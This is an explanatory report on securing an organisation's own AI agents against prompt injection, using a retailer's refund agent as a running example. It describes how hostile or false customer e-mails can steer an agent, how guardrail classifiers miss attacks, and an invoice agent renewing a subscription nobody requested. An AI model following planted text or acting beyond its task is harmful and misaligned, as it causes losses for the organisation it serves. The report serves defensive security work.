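# Securing an organisation's own AI agents: how it differs from securing third-party chatbots, and what guardrails miss

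## Agents, guardrails and the three kinds of application

An AI agent is a software application in which a language model chooses and calls tools, over several steps, to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database search, an e-mail client or a payment system. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes agents similarly, as systems that use external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

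The main security difference between an agent and a chatbot is that an agent's wrong output may already be a payment or a changed record, while a chatbot's wrong answer goes to a person who may or may not act on it. Suppliers protect both with guardrails. A guardrail is a check, usually a classifier or a second model, that inspects inputs, outputs or proposed tool calls and blocks those it classifies as harmful. How much it can stop depends on where it sits in the application and what passes through that point.

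### The agent loop

The example throughout this report is a retailer's refund agent. It reads customers' e-mails, looks up their orders, checks the refund policy on the company's wiki, issues refunds up to a limit and keeps notes from one case to the next. Like other agents, it consists of a model and a harness, which is the software that gives the model its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

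*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps apply to an agent that handles refunds. The harness first assembles the context, which contains the operator's instructions, the available tools and their descriptions, and the new material, here a customer's e-mail about a broken kettle. It sends this context to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a search for the customer's order. The model doesn't run tools itself, so the harness runs the search, appends the result to the context and sends the longer context back. On the next pass the model may return a request for the wiki page on damaged goods, and on the one after that a request for an $80 refund. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

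By that last pass, the operator's instructions, the customer's words, the order record and the wiki page are all in one sequence of text. Codex labels each item in its starting context with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should have, but the model still reads everything together. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The harness keeps the whole history in the context until it passes a set length, and then Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Something the agent read at the start of a case can therefore still affect its actions many steps later.

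OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, warns that a harness provides no isolation of its own; isolation comes from the environment it runs in and the controls around it. Bolin explains, for example, that Codex's sandbox, a restricted space for running commands, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other suppliers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

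### Tools, memory and credentials

The agent often connects to those outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. One MCP server might let the refund agent search the order database, and another might give it access to the payment system. The harness adds each server's tools to the list the model receives.

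A server can also change its tools in the middle of a conversation. Bolin discusses this as a performance problem, because a changed tool list makes the model process the prompt again. It can also be a security problem, because an update can add write actions to a connector that was approved when it could only read data. OpenAI advises organisations to keep newly exposed actions disabled until the responsible owner has reviewed them.

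Memory is whatever the agent carries from one step or case to the next. The refund agent might note that a customer has already had one replacement kettle, and the harness will put that note back into the context when the customer writes again. The note usually arrives without the e-mail it was based on. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent can carry a flawed premise forward in this way long after the source has gone.

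An agent's credentials are the keys and tokens that identify it to other systems. OpenAI recommends making them short-lived, limiting each to a single task and resource, and keeping them out of the agent's context. Even a well-protected credential gives the agent access to a system without establishing what it may properly do there. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its permissions, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract.

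### Who builds, configures and runs the application

Organisations come to use language models in three ways that bear on security.

A first-party agent is one that the organisation builds and runs itself, even if it rents the model. In this variant, the retailer's engineers write the refund agent's harness, connect it to the order database and the payment system, and set it to send each request to a model that an AI company hosts.

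A second-party agent is one that the organisation configures or commissions on a supplier's platform, with its own data and permissions. "Second-party" has no settled meaning in the literature, so this is a working definition. Here the retailer already keeps its customer records with a software supplier. A service manager sets up the refund agent inside that supplier's product by writing instructions, choosing tools from a menu and granting access. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for Copilot Studio, in which Microsoft handles the infrastructure and the customer builds the agent through a graphical interface.

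A third-party chatbot is an assistant that another company builds and runs and the organisation's staff only use. In the third variant, an employee pastes the kettle e-mail into a public chatbot and asks whether the customer should have a refund. The chatbot cannot reach the retailer's orders or money. But it can give bad advice that the employee may follow, and the customer's details have already left the company. Aim Security, a vendor, notes that public models may log or reuse such text where the organisation cannot see it. If the employee connects the chatbot to the company mailbox, however, the chatbot holds company data and permissions, and the case begins to resemble the second-party one.

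Vendors define these categories differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Straiker's *The Internal Blast Radius* uses a definition close to the one above, in which first-party agents are those an enterprise builds for itself and runs on its own infrastructure. But the examples in Straiker's *Three Roles, Three Blast Radii* are supplier platforms such as Microsoft Foundry and Snowflake Cortex, so a Straiker statistic about "first-party" agents may well include second-party ones. Obsidian Security groups Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock agents and Snowflake Cortex as agents "native" to a supplier's platform. OpenAI separates enterprise-managed from platform-managed agents by who operates the platform and the harness, which is the most useful test for borderline cases. For example, a retailer that writes its own harness and only rents the servers it runs on still has a first-party agent.

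The vendors also disagree about whether the distinction should affect security controls. Zenity divides enterprise AI into five types, separates the low-code agents that business users build from those that engineers write, and argues that controls for one type do not transfer to another. Airia distinguishes only between first-party and third-party agents and recommends one set of policies for both. Each company sells a product that suits its conclusion. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a retailer can write one refund policy for every type of application and still have nowhere to enforce it in a chatbot that another company runs.

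### Where guardrails sit

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents, lists four points at which a guardrail can scan for risks. They apply to the refund agent as follows.

| Position | What passes there | What a guardrail might look for |
|---|---|---|
| User input | A service employee's request to work through the day's refund e-mails | Attempts to override the operator's instructions |
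| Retrieved material | The customer's e-mail, the order record, the wiki page, old notes | Instructions hidden in the material |
| Proposed tool call | A refund of $80 on a given order | An action outside the task, or data on its way to a stranger |
| Final output | The agent's closing message | Private data or abusive content |

Other schemes divide the loop into more parts. Microsoft's specification for controlling agents while they run has eight interception points, including one at start-up and one at shutdown. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a library of guardrails, lists five kinds and describes input and output guardrails as the most common.

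A chatbot needs guardrails on user input and final output. An agent takes in most of its outside text, and does most of its damage, between those two points, when it calls tools and receives their responses. Foundry's checks on tool calls and responses are still in preview and run only if the customer includes them. A guardrail on a Foundry agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, if the agent's guardrail covers only user input and final output, all traffic between the agent and its tools goes unscanned, whatever the model's settings.

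The same text can also enter an application in different ways. The kettle e-mail is user input when the employee pastes it into a public chatbot, but retrieved material when the refund agent fetches it from a mailbox. A guardrail that inspects only user input won't check the e-mail the agent fetches.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working design for a coding agent, with checks at both middle positions. The first check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to take over the agent. The second, a classifier, reviews proposed actions before they run, except for some low-risk kinds. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own commentary. This keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier and prevents the agent's commentary from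 influencing its decision. However, the classifier sometimes lacks the facts it needs. It cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up, and a similar check on the refund agent could not tell whether the kettle was ever bought.

### Fixed rules outside the model

A deterministic control is a fixed rule that a component outside the model enforces, such as a permission, a spending limit or a network block. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for a refund tool, written in Cedar, a language for access rules. The rule permits a refund only if the user is "John" and the amount is below $500. The policy engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it.

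The engine compares a name, an action and a number. The e-mail isn't part of the comparison, so nothing a customer writes can make the engine approve a $900 refund. The engine also applies any mistakes in the rule as written. AWS states the requirement as "$500 or less", but the rule requires less than $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail.

The engine is also outside the agent's code. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway checks each tool call that passes through it against the rules before the call runs. The rules can depend on earlier actions in the same session, for example to keep a running total under a budget. They can also use a guardrail's score, in which case the rule applies a fixed threshold to a classifier's estimate.

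A spending limit does not check whether a refund is deserved. An $80 refund for a kettle that never broke passes the sample rule, and so do ten such refunds in ten separate sessions. OpenAI therefore treats fixed rules and model-based review as different tools. A review model can flag ambiguous cases and recommend that a person look at them, but it should never be the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically. Human approval also has a weakness, since Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests.

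### Prompt injection and how tests measure it

Direct prompt injection is text that a user types to make the model disregard its operator's instructions. Indirect prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, such as an e-mail, a web page or a tool result, that gives the agent instructions. The Frontier Model Forum traces both to the lack of clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, and gives the example of a stranger's e-mail with hidden text that tells an agent to collect and forward private messages. A customer's manipulative e-mail to the refund agent is indirect injection because the customer is not the agent's user and the agent encounters the text in material it reads. An edited wiki page or an old note could carry the same instructions.

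Researchers usually report an attack success rate for such attacks, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends on what counts as the goal. A test that counts refunds the model proposes will give a higher rate than one that counts refunds the payment system completes. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 5% rate per attempt becomes about 64% over twenty e-mails. Real attempts are seldom independent, but an attacker can send any number of messages to a refund address.

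A guardrail can raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless input or action, or miss a harmful one and let it through. Anthropic's figures for a version of its action classifier that ran on Sonnet 4.6 show that reducing false alarms increased misses. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and cut false alarms to 0.4%, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

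If the same false-alarm rates held for a refund agent with five checked calls per case, the first stage alone would interrupt about a third of honest cases and the full system about one in fifty. That difference explains why Anthropic accepted the extra misses. The 17% miss rate is based on roughly nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. A miss rate also differs from an attack success rate, because an injected instruction must first steer the model, then get past the guardrail, and then stay within any fixed limit.

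All these numbers cover only the attacks that the testers tried. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack to beat a particular defence, for instance by sending variants of an e-mail until one gets past the classifier. A retailer can infer little from a low success rate for a fixed set of known attacks about how its defence would hold up against someone who can keep rewriting the message and see which versions produce a refund.

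## What an organisation controls in each kind of application

If a customer finds wording that wins undeserved refunds from a retailer's AI software, the retailer's response depends on who runs the software. The retailer can rewrite an agent it built. On a supplier's platform, it can change the settings the supplier offers. With a public chatbot, it can do little except tell staff to stop using it. Cloud companies, AI developers and a government agency have published frameworks that assign security duties to suppliers and customers. These frameworks use different criteria, so the same agent can look like the supplier's responsibility under one and the customer's under another.

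### Ownership and agency

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* has five scopes, ordered from the least to the greatest ownership of the model and its data. In Scope 1, staff use a public service, such as a chat website where an employee collects ideas for a marketing campaign. Scope 2 covers business software with AI features, such as a scheduling application that drafts meeting agendas. In Scope 3, the organisation uses another company's model to build its own application, such as a customer support chatbot that draws on the organisation's data. In Scope 4, it fine-tunes an existing model with its own data, and in Scope 5 it trains a model from scratch.

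AWS considers five disciplines across these scopes: governance and compliance, legal and privacy, risk management, controls, and resilience. The customer's work changes most between Scope 2 and Scope 3. In Scopes 1 and 2, the customer mainly reads the provider's terms, assesses its risk management and checks that the service will be available. AWS advises customers to prefer public, non-proprietary data in Scope 1. In Scope 2, it expects contractual protections and a way to stop the provider from training models on the customer's data. From Scope 3 upwards, the customer has to model threats to its own application, especially prompt injection.

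A third-party chatbot is in Scope 1, or in Scope 2 if the organisation has a business contract for it. The retailer's own refund agent is in Scope 3 because the retailer rents the model. Fine-tuning the model would move the agent to Scope 4. This would not change what the agent can do in the payment system, but it would add duties about training data. AWS recommends classifying a model at the level of the most sensitive data in its training set. It also says the only fully effective way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and retrain. The retailer largely avoids these problems if the agent looks up order records when it needs them.

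The second-party agent fits neither Scope 2 nor Scope 3 well. The retailer buys a finished product, as in Scope 2, but it also writes instructions, connects data and grants permissions, as in Scope 3. A security team that puts the agent in Scope 2 might study the contract but never work out how a hostile e-mail could cause the agent to misuse its permission to issue refunds.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* classifies agents into four scopes by how freely they act, and illustrates them with a meeting scheduler. With no agency, the scheduler searches calendars and suggests times but cannot book anything. With prescribed agency, it prepares invitations that a person must approve. With supervised agency, a person asks for a meeting and the scheduler books it without further approval. With full agency, it reads in one meeting's notes that the participants agreed to meet again next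 week, and sends the invitations without being asked.

Following these designs, the retailer could build the refund agent to recommend refunds, prepare them for approval, issue them once an employee starts the day's run, or start by itself whenever an e-mail arrives. In the last design, a customer's message starts the agent and supplies much of what it reads, so an attacker can choose when the agent runs as well as what it reads.

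AWS lists six security dimensions that need more work as agency increases: identity, memory, logging, guardrails and isolation, operating limits, and coordination with tools and other systems. For identity, ordinary user logins and a read-only service account are enough at low levels of agency. More independent agents need credentials issued only when a task requires them, and repeated identity checks during long sessions. Logging expands from a record of workflow steps to a tamper-evident record of what the agent did and why.

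AWS allows the operating limits of agents with more agency to adjust to the context, provided that a fully independent agent never leaves the bounds of its designed purpose. Adjustable limits are questionable for an agent that reads customers' e-mails, because customers supply part of the context and might be able to influence the limits.

Agency also accounts for only part of the danger. A read-only agent has no agency on AWS's scale, yet it may be able to read thousands of order records. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves the drafts can hold back one that contains private data, but the agent has already read the records, and its permissions may still let it disclose them another way.

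### Who operates the harness

OpenAI assigns duties more directly by distinguishing enterprise-managed from platform-managed agents. An enterprise that manages its own agent runs it on infrastructure it controls and manages the credentials and access rules. The model provider only runs the model and processes the data it receives. When a provider operates the platform and the harness, it takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping its customers separate from one another. The enterprise still decides who may start the agent, which data and applications it may reach, how much authority it has and when a person must approve an action.

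If a platform stores credentials, OpenAI expects the platform to protect them and enforce the access they give. The enterprise has to keep that access narrow and check that the settings work as it intended.

The location of a harness does not determine who operates it. A harness on an employee's laptop can use a model in a provider's data centre, and a harness in the cloud may belong to the enterprise or to a supplier. Under OpenAI's rule for hybrid arrangements, a customer remains responsible for a connector it runs inside its own network, even when a supplier's remote agent sends the request. A retailer with a second-party refund agent can enforce a limit in its own connector to the payment system without the supplier's help.

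Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model. The application layer connects the model to data and tools, and includes connectors and plugins. The usage layer covers how people use the application, including staff inputs, acceptable-use policies and human oversight. The provider typically secures the physical infrastructure and the hosting of the model. Who is responsible for the rest depends on whether the customer buys finished software, a development platform or bare infrastructure.

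Microsoft generally assigns responsibility to whoever performs the task, but a provider may offer a control as a configuration option. Such a control has no effect until the customer turns it on, so a customer who assumes the supplier has done so is left unprotected. Foundry's checks on tool calls, for example, are optional. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished services such as its Copilot products, since these require the least expertise. This advice suits Microsoft's business, and a customer who follows it gives up much of its ability to inspect and repair the application.

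The Frontier Model Forum assigns duties to five roles. Developers anticipate how others will use their models and work on defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory. Deployers restrict the agent's environment and access, monitor it and, where appropriate, keep audit logs. Tooling and harness providers supply parts that developers and deployers build in. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to give it. Third parties that the agent deals with, such as merchants and websites, may be able to detect how much authority it has.

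One company can have several of these roles. A retailer with a first-party refund agent deploys it and writes the harness. It is less clear whether the retailer is a developer, because the Forum uses "developer" in one passage for those who build the agent or its underlying system and in another for those responsible for the underlying model. A retailer that sees itself only as a deployer may leave the model company to protect the agent's notes, but the model company can do little to protect them if the retailer wrote the code that stores them.

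*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), is written for system owners. The agency released it for public consultation in June as an addendum to its 2024 guidelines, which set out security principles for the whole life of an AI system. A companion guide lists practical measures that owners may consider. Guidance written for owners makes it harder for an organisation to leave everything to its suppliers. But if an agent runs on a supplier's platform, its owner can carry out a measure inside the harness only if the supplier has built a control for it.

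An organisation can learn from such documents who is meant to do what, but not whether the arrangement works. AWS, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum do not compare organisations that followed their advice with organisations that did not. If a supplier promises to keep each customer's data separate, only tests and experience can show that it does. The documents are more useful for finding duties that nobody has accepted, such as protecting the refund agent's notes.

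### Control over each part of the application

The frameworks do not compare the three kinds of application part by part, but their divisions can be applied to the three variants of the refund case. The entries for the second-party agent and the chatbot are inferences about typical arrangements, and a contract may give the customer more or less control.

| | First-party agent | Second-party agent | Third-party chatbot |
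|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The organisation writes them | The organisation writes them within the supplier's product | The supplier writes them; staff control only their own prompts |
| Tools | The organisation builds or approves each one | The organisation chooses from the supplier's menu or adds its own | The supplier decides what is available; staff or administrators enable connectors |
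| Credentials | The organisation issues, limits and revokes them | The supplier may store them; the organisation decides what access they give | None for company systems until someone connects an account |
| Retrieved data | The organisation selects and filters it | The organisation chooses the sources; the supplier's harness fetches the data | Whatever staff paste or upload, and the contents of connected accounts |
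| Memory | The organisation decides what to keep and for how long | The supplier stores it; the organisation uses the available settings | The supplier keeps it under its own terms |
| Logs | The organisation can record every step of the harness | The organisation sees the events that the supplier makes available | The supplier holds them; access depends on the contract |
| Placement of guardrails | Anywhere in the loop | At the points the supplier offers, and in the organisation's own connectors | Inside the service, the supplier decides; the organisation can check text before it leaves |
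| Right to test | Broad for its own code; the model supplier's terms still apply | Its own configuration; the platform only as the supplier permits | Only what the supplier's terms allow |
| Ability to repair | The organisation changes the code, tools and permissions; the model supplier changes the model | The organisation changes settings; the supplier repairs the harness | The organisation restricts use and waits for the supplier |

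The row on retrieved data matters because, as AWS points out, foundation models have no access control for the data in their context. If the harness loads two customers' orders, nothing in the model reliably keeps one customer's address out of a message to the other. AWS therefore recommends applying access rules before the data enters the context. In a first-party agent, the retailer's engineers can write a search that returns only the orders of the customer who sent the e-mail. A service manager on a supplier's platform can do the same only if the connector has a suitable filter.

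A retailer needs logs to find the cause of a bad refund. OpenAI's minimum list of what to log includes who started the task, which agent carried it out, the relevant context and policy, the tool call and its destination, any approvals, and the result. A retailer that runs the harness can record all of this. A retailer that uses a platform may not have access to parts of the infrastructure, so OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply. If the log contains the $80 refund but not the old note that led to it, the retailer can't find out why the agent issued the refund.

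Testing depends on similar access. With a first-party agent, the retailer can connect a copy to a dummy payment system, send it hostile e-mails, then change the code and resend them. On a supplier's platform, it can try those e-mails on its own configuration, but other customers use the same underlying service and the supplier may forbid attacks on it. OpenAI suggests asking outside services for their threat models and past security audits. An audit describes what the auditors examined at the time, and the supplier may have changed the platform since.

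The last row would matter if a false note in the refund agent's memory caused it to pay the same customer every week. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations, because a token may still work after the task stops, and revoking a credential does not halt work already in progress. With a first-party agent, the retailer can do both, and it can also delete the note and rewrite the code that accepted it. With a second-party agent, the retailer might be able to block refunds at its payment system but need the supplier to end the running task or change how the harness stores notes. The two companies need to agree in advance who does what, since the agent may keep issuing refunds while they discuss it.

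### Outsiders who act through the agent

With a third-party chatbot, the organisation mainly governs its own staff by deciding who may use the chatbot, what data they may enter and which connectors they may enable. For the usage layer, Microsoft similarly advises organisations to update their acceptable-use policy and teach staff how AI applications differ from ordinary software and how attackers use convincing fake text, voices and videos. If the chatbot gives an employee bad advice about refunding a broken kettle, the employee still has to issue the refund with their own login, and their usual limits apply.

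The first-party refund agent can log in to the retailer's payment system, and it reads e-mails from people who have no account on the retailer's internal systems. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. AWS discusses the problem under identity and says that an agent must not let a person or system do more than the initiating party is entitled to do.

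AWS's rule is sensible but does not fully cover the refund agent. The employee who starts the day's run is entitled to issue refunds, so every refund within the employee's limit passes a check of the initiator's rights. The customer whose e-mail led to the refund has no such right, but this check does not cover the customer, who did not initiate the run. OpenAI states a stricter principle, that untrusted content must not be able to authorise a consequential action by itself. It recommends tracing the path from each source of untrusted text to the action it could cause, and finding an independent limit on that action.

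OpenAI also describes what an agent could do in three ways. The agent's reachable surface is the data, systems and destinations it can reach and the actions it can take. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the controls have worked. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can produce before someone or something else has to make another decision.

Suppose the refund agent can read every order, issue refunds of up to $499 and process 40 e-mails overnight without review. Its reachable surface includes all the order records and the payment system. If all 40 e-mails are fraudulent and succeed, the agent pays out $19,960, 40 times the limit on a single refund, before an employee sees the results. If the payment system required approval for any refund that would take the night's total above $1,000, the agent could pay out at most $1,000 without approval,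 however persuasive the e-mails were. That rule would not stop the agent from including private order details in a message.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that agents facing the public receive more untrusted input, while agents inside an organisation can also become insider threats. An internal agent may still read outside material. For instance, an agent that only the finance department uses will read invoices from other companies. The retailer therefore has to identify everyone who can put text into the agent's context, including people who are not authorised users.

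### Split duties on a supplier's platform

A second-party agent has the same problem with outsiders, but the customer and the supplier each control only part of the defence. According to the security vendor Pluto Security, Microsoft's part in Copilot Studio includes the software that coordinates the agent, and the customer's part includes the agent's knowledge sources and the addresses of any MCP servers it uses.

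The customer controls a large part of the setup. Microsoft offers agent builders, whom it calls makers, more than 1,500 connectors, and they can also write their own. According to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*, every maker can use every connector by default. Administrators can restrict connectors with data policies, which also cover outbound web requests, the events that start an agent and the channels people use to reach it. The retailer could use such a policy to keep the refund agent from sending requests to arbitrary websites.

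Microsoft rates the effort of setting up these policies as medium because security staff, platform engineers and makers have to agree on how to classify the connectors. If they agree only after agents have been built, those that break the new policy will fail when someone tries to publish or run them. A retailer that depends on a refund agent then has a reason to exempt it, so the policy is easier to introduce before makers start building.

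Some decisions remain with the supplier. Microsoft says that customers cannot disable agent creation in Copilot Studio, and advises them to use data policies to prevent anyone from chatting with an unwanted agent. Blocking chat may not be enough to stop a refund agent that starts when an e-mail arrives. The retailer would also have to restrict that trigger.

Microsoft lets customers check some of what happens on the platform. Administrators can see audit logs of what makers do, and makers can see the protection status of their agents. With an optional feature called customer lockbox, Microsoft's support engineers get temporary access to business data only after an administrator approves. A record of who changed an agent's settings helps when a maker has granted too much access. It is less useful for explaining why the agent paid a particular refund, which requires a record of what the agent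 read and did.

Because the duties are split, the agent can issue a bad refund even when one of the companies did its part correctly. The supplier may run the harness without fault while the agent uses a permission that the service manager should never have granted. Or the service manager may choose narrow permissions, but a flaw in the platform makes them ineffective. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For the retailer, this means setting the refund limit in its own payment system as well as in the supplier's menu, so that the limit still holds if the platform fails to apply it.

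### Chatbots with connectors

The best objection to the three categories is that they are merging. The Frontier Model Forum counts conversational assistants as agents because they can now run code and connect to other services. Microsoft says agents added to Microsoft 365 Copilot can use a person's prompts, conversation history and company data to complete a command. If an employee connects a public chatbot to the company mailbox, an outsider can reach the chatbot by e-mail, just as a customer can reach the refund agent. Airia's proposal for one set of policies for all agents therefore looks reasonable.

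A single policy for agents and chatbots also has advantages. Attackers do not care who built the software, and a payment system can apply the same rule to any program that connects to it, such as requiring approval for automated refunds of more than $500. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of agents regardless of who operates them. Separate programmes could also leave a gap, since the agent team may ignore a connected chatbot and the chatbot team may check only what staff paste into it.

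But the connector changes only some rows of the table. The chatbot gains tools, credentials and a source of outside text, while the supplier still writes the system instructions, places the guardrails inside the service, keeps the logs and fixes faults. The application now has many of an agent's risks, but the organisation has little more control over it than it had over the original chatbot, so it would still struggle to enforce a single policy there.

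Connected chatbots also differ from second-party agents in who grants the access. A service manager who configures a refund agent can give it a separate identity with access only to orders and refunds. An employee who connects a mailbox usually gives the chatbot some of their own access, which may cover years of correspondence unrelated to refunds. The chatbot's actions may then appear in the company's records as the employee's. OpenAI advises against treating an agent and a worker as the same identity, partly because investigators need to tell their actions apart.

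AWS's two matrices classify applications by agency and by ownership. An application with more agency needs more protection, and an organisation with more ownership of the application can provide more of that protection itself. A connected chatbot can have high agency but low ownership. The organisation cannot rewrite the chatbot, so it has to reduce what the chatbot can do or choose an application it controls better.

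The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to reduce it. Some products let users allow a tool for a single task or grant one-time access to sensitive information, and some have a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. The Forum also cites a warning by the software developer Simon Willison about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A mailbox connector that can read and send messages provides all three. Administrators can remove one obvious way for private data to leave by letting the chatbot read mail but not send it, though they would also have to check whether it can open web links or use other connectors.

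None of these measures helps when an employee copies a customer's e-mail into a chatbot with no connection to the company. The retailer then depends on its instructions to staff and any checks on their devices or network. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools. If the official refund agent requires approval for every $10 refund, some employees may find it quicker to paste the e-mail into a public chatbot.

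## What guardrails can and cannot tell from text, in theory

A guardrail on the refund agent classifies a customer's e-mail mainly by its wording. Language models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data, so the approach that solved a similar problem with hostile input in databases doesn't work for them, though many expect it to. A separate filter can't fully replace that boundary, because the wording of a message often doesn't show whether the message is legitimate.

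### Instructions and data in one sequence

Suppose the retailer's website lets staff search for orders by surname, and its code pastes whatever they type directly into a query written in SQL, the standard language for databases. Someone can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, and it can let an attacker copy or change an entire database.

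The reliable fix is a parameterised query, in which the code sends the database a query with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database has already parsed the commands, so it searches for a customer whose surname is the fragment of SQL and finds nobody. The developer doesn't need to recognise attacks, because no surname can become a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models offer no such fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the operator's instructions and the kettle e-mail both affect that prediction, whatever role labels the harness attaches. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that text from tools and legitimate instructions pass through the same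 attention mechanisms, which combine information from different parts of the model's context.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, put the problem mathematically. A model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The word "refund" gets the same vector in the retailer's policy as in a customer's e-mail. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding text, so the two vectors may drift apart. Suppose someone must tell from a vector alone whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, and both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

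½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce vectors with identical distributions and 1 if their vectors never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best method is wrong 1% of the time.

Overlap is certain in the first layer because instructions and e-mails share common words. Pant and colleagues assume some overlap in later layers but do not prove it. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but gives little indication of how often a well-trained model confuses instructions with e-mails. It also does not cover systems in which an external policy engine authorises the tool calls, like the engine that enforces the retailer's Cedar rule.

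*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on AI screening of job applications, describes several attempts to build a boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. One reserves special delimiter tokens for the system designer and trains the model to follow instructions only from the designer's part of the prompt. Another adds a privilege level to the vectors, and a third makes the separation part of the model's architecture. A retailer that rents its model can't make these changes and has to rely on what the supplier has done.

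David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as a payment program that never checks who made a request, by adding the check. A language model has no reliable record of who wrote each sentence, so the same kind of check would not be reliable. He concludes that organisations can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but may never eliminate it the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

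### The same sentence from a manager and a customer

Even though a guardrail is a separate program, it cannot always tell from text alone which instructions don't belong. For example, a retailer's service manager, who has the authority to approve refunds, may write, "Refund this order in full without waiting for the return." The customer who would receive the money could write the same sentence without that authority. A classifier that receives only this sentence has to give it the same score in both cases, so it must either block both requests or allow both. More training data or a larger classifier would not change this, because the input is identical.

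OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise defines the attack by its source, a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a conference talk from the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler makes the related point that the classes of safe and dangerous inputs can overlap. He regards guardrails as statistical measures that can add protection but cannot serve as a security boundary.

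The retailer can improve matters by giving the guardrail the source of the sentence as well as its text. The harness has a record of whether text came from the employee's screen or from the customer mailbox, and it can pass that on. This settles the simple case, but it helps less when a manager forwards a customer's e-mail with the words "please sort this out", which may or may not approve what the customer asked for.

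Most detectors judge untrusted text by itself, according to *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026). The paper's detector also uses the user's request and the rest of the document. It converts the request and document into a vector, repeats this with one sentence removed, and takes the difference as a measure of what the sentence adds. A classifier then uses this difference and a vector for the sentence alone. An order to transfer money would stand out in a document about meeting times, but when the task involves a refund e-mail, a request for money is expected, so the context may make a dishonest request look normal.

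Detectors can also miss an instruction because it sounds harmless. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors gave scores close to zero to a mildly worded instruction hidden in a document.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as planted content meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one case, a user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in their evidence. The buyer has no authority over the amount, so the claim is an attack even if it reads as a statement of fact.

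A guardrail can apply this definition only if it has information about who may decide what. Zhang and colleagues include that information in the user's request in every case. An employee at the retailer is more likely to ask the agent to work through the day's e-mails without saying who may decide what. Some of the relevant context may also be impossible to verify when the agent has to act. Zhang and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) for this difficulty.

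### False facts without instructions

A customer can get an undeserved refund without giving the agent any instruction. If a customer e-mails "The kettle arrived cracked" when it was intact, the agent may issue the refund by correctly applying the retailer's policy on damaged goods. This is a false-fact attack, in which planted false information, rather than an instruction, leads the agent to a harmful action. A detector that looks for instructions would miss it, and the wording alone doesn't show that the claim is false, because an honest customer with a cracked kettle would write the same sentence.

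*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI-assisted digital investigations, finds that current defences share the assumption that an injection arrives as an instruction. DataSentinel, for example, inserts its own instruction and flags any input that overrides it. An input that only makes a false claim doesn't override that instruction, so DataSentinel doesn't flag it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares detecting a sophisticated attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

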